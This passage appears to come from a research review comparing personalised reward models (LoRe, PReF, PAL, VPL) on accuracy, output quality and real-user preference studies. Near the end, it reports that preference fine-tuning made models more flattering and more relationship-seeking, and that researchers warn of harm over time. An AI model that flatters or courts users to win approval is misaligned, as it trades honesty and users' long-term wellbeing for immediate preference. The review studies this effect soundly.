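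Two earlier methods, PAL and VPL, served as baselines. PAL places each user's ideal point among several learned prototypes and scores responses by their distance from it. VPL uses a neural network to turn a user's past answers into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons, with α = 0.001 for PersonalLLM and 150 answers per training user for TL;DR.

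| Method | PersonalLLM, training users | PersonalLLM, new users | TL;DR, training users | TL;DR, new users | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 78.4% | 76.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One reward for everyone | 86.3% | 86.4% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.5% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 85.0% | 86.5% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.0% |
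| LoRe | 94.3% | 93.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

New users gave 9 answers in PersonalLLM, 50 in TL;DR and about 4 in PRISM. On all three datasets, LoRe's accuracy for new users rose steadily with the number of answers, while that of VPL and PAL barely changed. These results concern estimation error, and they suggest that LoRe needs far fewer answers than the bounds require. On TL;DR, however, its lead over one reward for everyone is only 2 to 3 points, and each figure varies by about 1 point between random splits.

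The PRISM result is the most surprising because LoRe led by 10 points for new users with four answers, whereas in Barreto and colleagues' experiments the generic reward worked better for users with five or fewer. The constraint on the weights may explain part of the difference.

### PReF

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduce PReF, which also builds user rewards from shared features but leaves the weights unconstrained. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, computes the features. Because the fit is non-convex, training starts from a simpler problem:

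1. Arrange the answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition of the table gives initial user weights and an initial feature vector for each pair.
2. Train the network to reproduce these feature vectors from the text.
3. Refine the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.

The penalty fixes the relative scale of features and weights but not their rotation. Without the first step, results varied much more between runs, especially for new users, so training may miss the best fit in practice.

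For a new user, PReF also fits only the weights. It next asks the question whose answer is most uncertain given the earlier answers. The paper's confidence bound contains a factor e^J for J features, which is about 3,000 for J = 8. This factor is the same for every candidate question, so it weakens the guarantee without changing which question PReF picks. In practice, 15 chosen questions were as useful as over 40 random ones.

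Step 1 needs pairs judged by several users, which PRISM lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept the PRISM profiles but had GPT-4o play the participants, with 50 simulated users judging each pair, for a total of about 110,000 judgments. In their second dataset, Attributes, 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal", all judged the same 100 pairs.

On both datasets, PReF predicted preferences better than a single shared reward after five answers. Fitting a separate reward to one user's answers took over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed. On Attributes, the researchers also used each learned reward to produce responses and had a language model judge them against those of the unpersonalised model:

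| Method | Win rate after 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

With 40 answers per user, adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement on the simulated PRISM users. Because GPT-4o simulated these users, the result reflects the number of dimensions in its imitations of people, which may be smaller than the number in people's actual tastes.

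Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each compared 15 pairs of responses so that PReF could learn their weights, and then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised revision of it. The volunteers chose the revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This test uses real people and covers the whole process, from their initial comparisons to the quality of the responses they receive. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each person's own weights, because some revisions might please almost everyone. Offering volunteers revisions chosen for somebody else would separate the two effects.

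### Later comparisons of accuracy

Other researchers have had less success with LoRe and PReF. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a new run on PersonalLLM at α = 0.001. A single reward for all users was 90.4% accurate, compared with 89.0% for LoRe, 87.7% for PReF and 95.3% for the paper's own method. PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for training users but 81.1% for new ones. The population has about ten types of user, so new users have much the same tastes as the training users. The drop therefore probably comes from errors in estimating new users' weights, not from missing features.

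On PRISM, every personalised reward that Rezk and colleagues tested did worse than a single reward for everyone. In their main comparison, which used one test answer per user, the single reward scored 77.9% and the best personalised one 74.3%. The gap between the single reward and the best personalised one was smaller on all the test answers, where the single reward scored 64.5%, PReF 62.7%, PAL 62.5%, VPL 60.3% and LoRe 56.5%. A variant of LoRe that alternates between updating features and weights reached 60.3%.

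Rezk and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, whereas the LoRe experiment used frozen embeddings from a large one, and they had about 27,000 training comparisons instead of 2,500. More data helps the single reward too, particularly when the prompts indicate users' preferences. Rezk and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier papers to published code that doesn't reproduce the reported results, missing comparisons with unpersonalised rewards, and inconsistent choices of data.

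The worker study by Shashidhar and colleagues provides little evidence either way. They learned a vector for each of 21 TL;DR workers, split the workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each group. The group models had accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a single model for all the workers. These accuracies are barely above chance, on data where the shared reward of Bose and colleagues reached over 60%. Shashidhar and colleagues give no error bars and call their work preliminary.

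The paper also has only weak evidence that workers resemble or oppose each other. It compares them using vectors with eight entries, and the most extreme cosine similarities it lists are 0.80 and −0.88. Among 21 random vectors with eight entries, we would expect about two of the 210 pairs to have a similarity above 0.8 or below −0.8.

### From accuracy to output

Rezk and colleagues also test whether a more accurate reward leads to better responses. They use reward-guided decoding, which needs no separate language model for each user. At each step, it adds a multiple of the learned reward to the log-probability of each likely next token and picks the token with the highest total. They measure policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score, summed over the tokens, is higher for the response the user preferred.

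Pref-LaMP, a dataset built from researchers' abstracts and titles, tests the quality of the model's actual output. In each pair, the preferred title is the author's own and the rejected one comes from a similar paper. The language model writes a title for an abstract, and the ROUGE-1 score measures how many words that title shares with the author's. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on TL;DR and a 7-billion-parameter one on Pref-LaMP.

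| Method | TL;DR reward accuracy | TL;DR policy accuracy | Pref-LaMP reward accuracy | Pref-LaMP ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 73.7% | 60.3% | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| No reward | – | 64.6% | – | 45.5 |
| User's earlier examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

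On TL;DR, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. With only eight methods compared, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.29 when the rankings are unrelated, so a moderate relationship remains possible. On Pref-LaMP, the correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size.

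The theory offers a possible explanation for why low preference loss did not lead to low regret in these tests. Guided decoding needs rewards for unfinished responses, but the training comparisons contain only finished ones, so the coverage condition fails at almost every token. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that a method designed to score unfinished text did no better overall.

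The decoding may also respond too weakly to the reward for the reward's accuracy to matter much. LoRe and the shared reward differ by 19 points in accuracy on Pref-LaMP, but their ROUGE-1 scores differ by only 0.01. Another limitation is that a reward model can often identify which of the two titles is the author's by how well each fits the abstract, without any information about the author's style.

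The shared reward scored titles generated with its guidance above unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, although their ROUGE-1 was only half a point higher. The decoding searches for titles with a high learned reward, so the usual evaluation, which uses that same reward to compare titles, can't measure the improvement.

The finding may not extend to systems that choose among finished responses. *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, reports that its accuracy scores are better than other benchmarks' scores at predicting the quality of best-of-N selection and of policies trained by reinforcement learning. The best model in its tests scored below 76% in every subject area, and larger reward models weren't consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

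### Choosing among finished responses

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) directly measured something close to regret in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses and scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures word sequences shared with a reference text for that user. On nine datasets, the best of four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of the improvement available from always picking the response with the highest ROUGE-L score. On three question-answering datasets, that model's choice was no better than a single random sample.

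Ma and colleagues then compared PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe on the same embeddings, with about 2.8 million parameters each. The task was to explain why a product or place suits a particular user. Each user contributed comparisons from up to eight past interactions. A fifth model, their own ranker, received a summary of the user but none of these comparisons. The table gives ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the response each method chose out of 64.

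| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Ranker without user comparisons | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |

When the researchers gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters, the score changed by at most 0.08 for every trained method. The parameters evidently contained almost no useful information about individual users. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which already included a user summary, so all 64 candidates were personalised before selection. Eight interactions may also be too few to learn much about a user. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Its labels also come from overlap with a reference text rather than from people's choices.

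### What people preferred two years later

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 of them took part. Each talked with four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model, and the second had a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the third on everyone's PRISM answers together. For the fourth, they also learned an input vector for each participant as a weighted combination of shared vectors. This applies the shared-features idea inside a language model.

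Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one had only a marginal advantage over the one trained on pooled answers. This is the most direct evidence about real users, and it agrees better with the PRISM results of Rezk and colleagues than with those of Bose and colleagues. It covers only one personalisation method, and some tastes may have changed in two years. The small advantage could mean that participants mostly wanted the same things, or that their few PRISM conversations revealed too little about what each wanted.

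Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in short tests, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could be harmful over time. A reward that predicts immediate choices perfectly would still not account for any later harm.

More information about a user doesn't guarantee a better response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared responses that used their stored personal details with responses that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised response 39% of the time and the unpersonalised one 42% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

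Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order as people did. But they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own repeated judgements would, and they were much more alike than the people they imitated. PReF's results on PRISM also rely on answers from GPT-4o playing the participants, so they may understate how complex people's tastes are and how hard they are to learn from a few answers.
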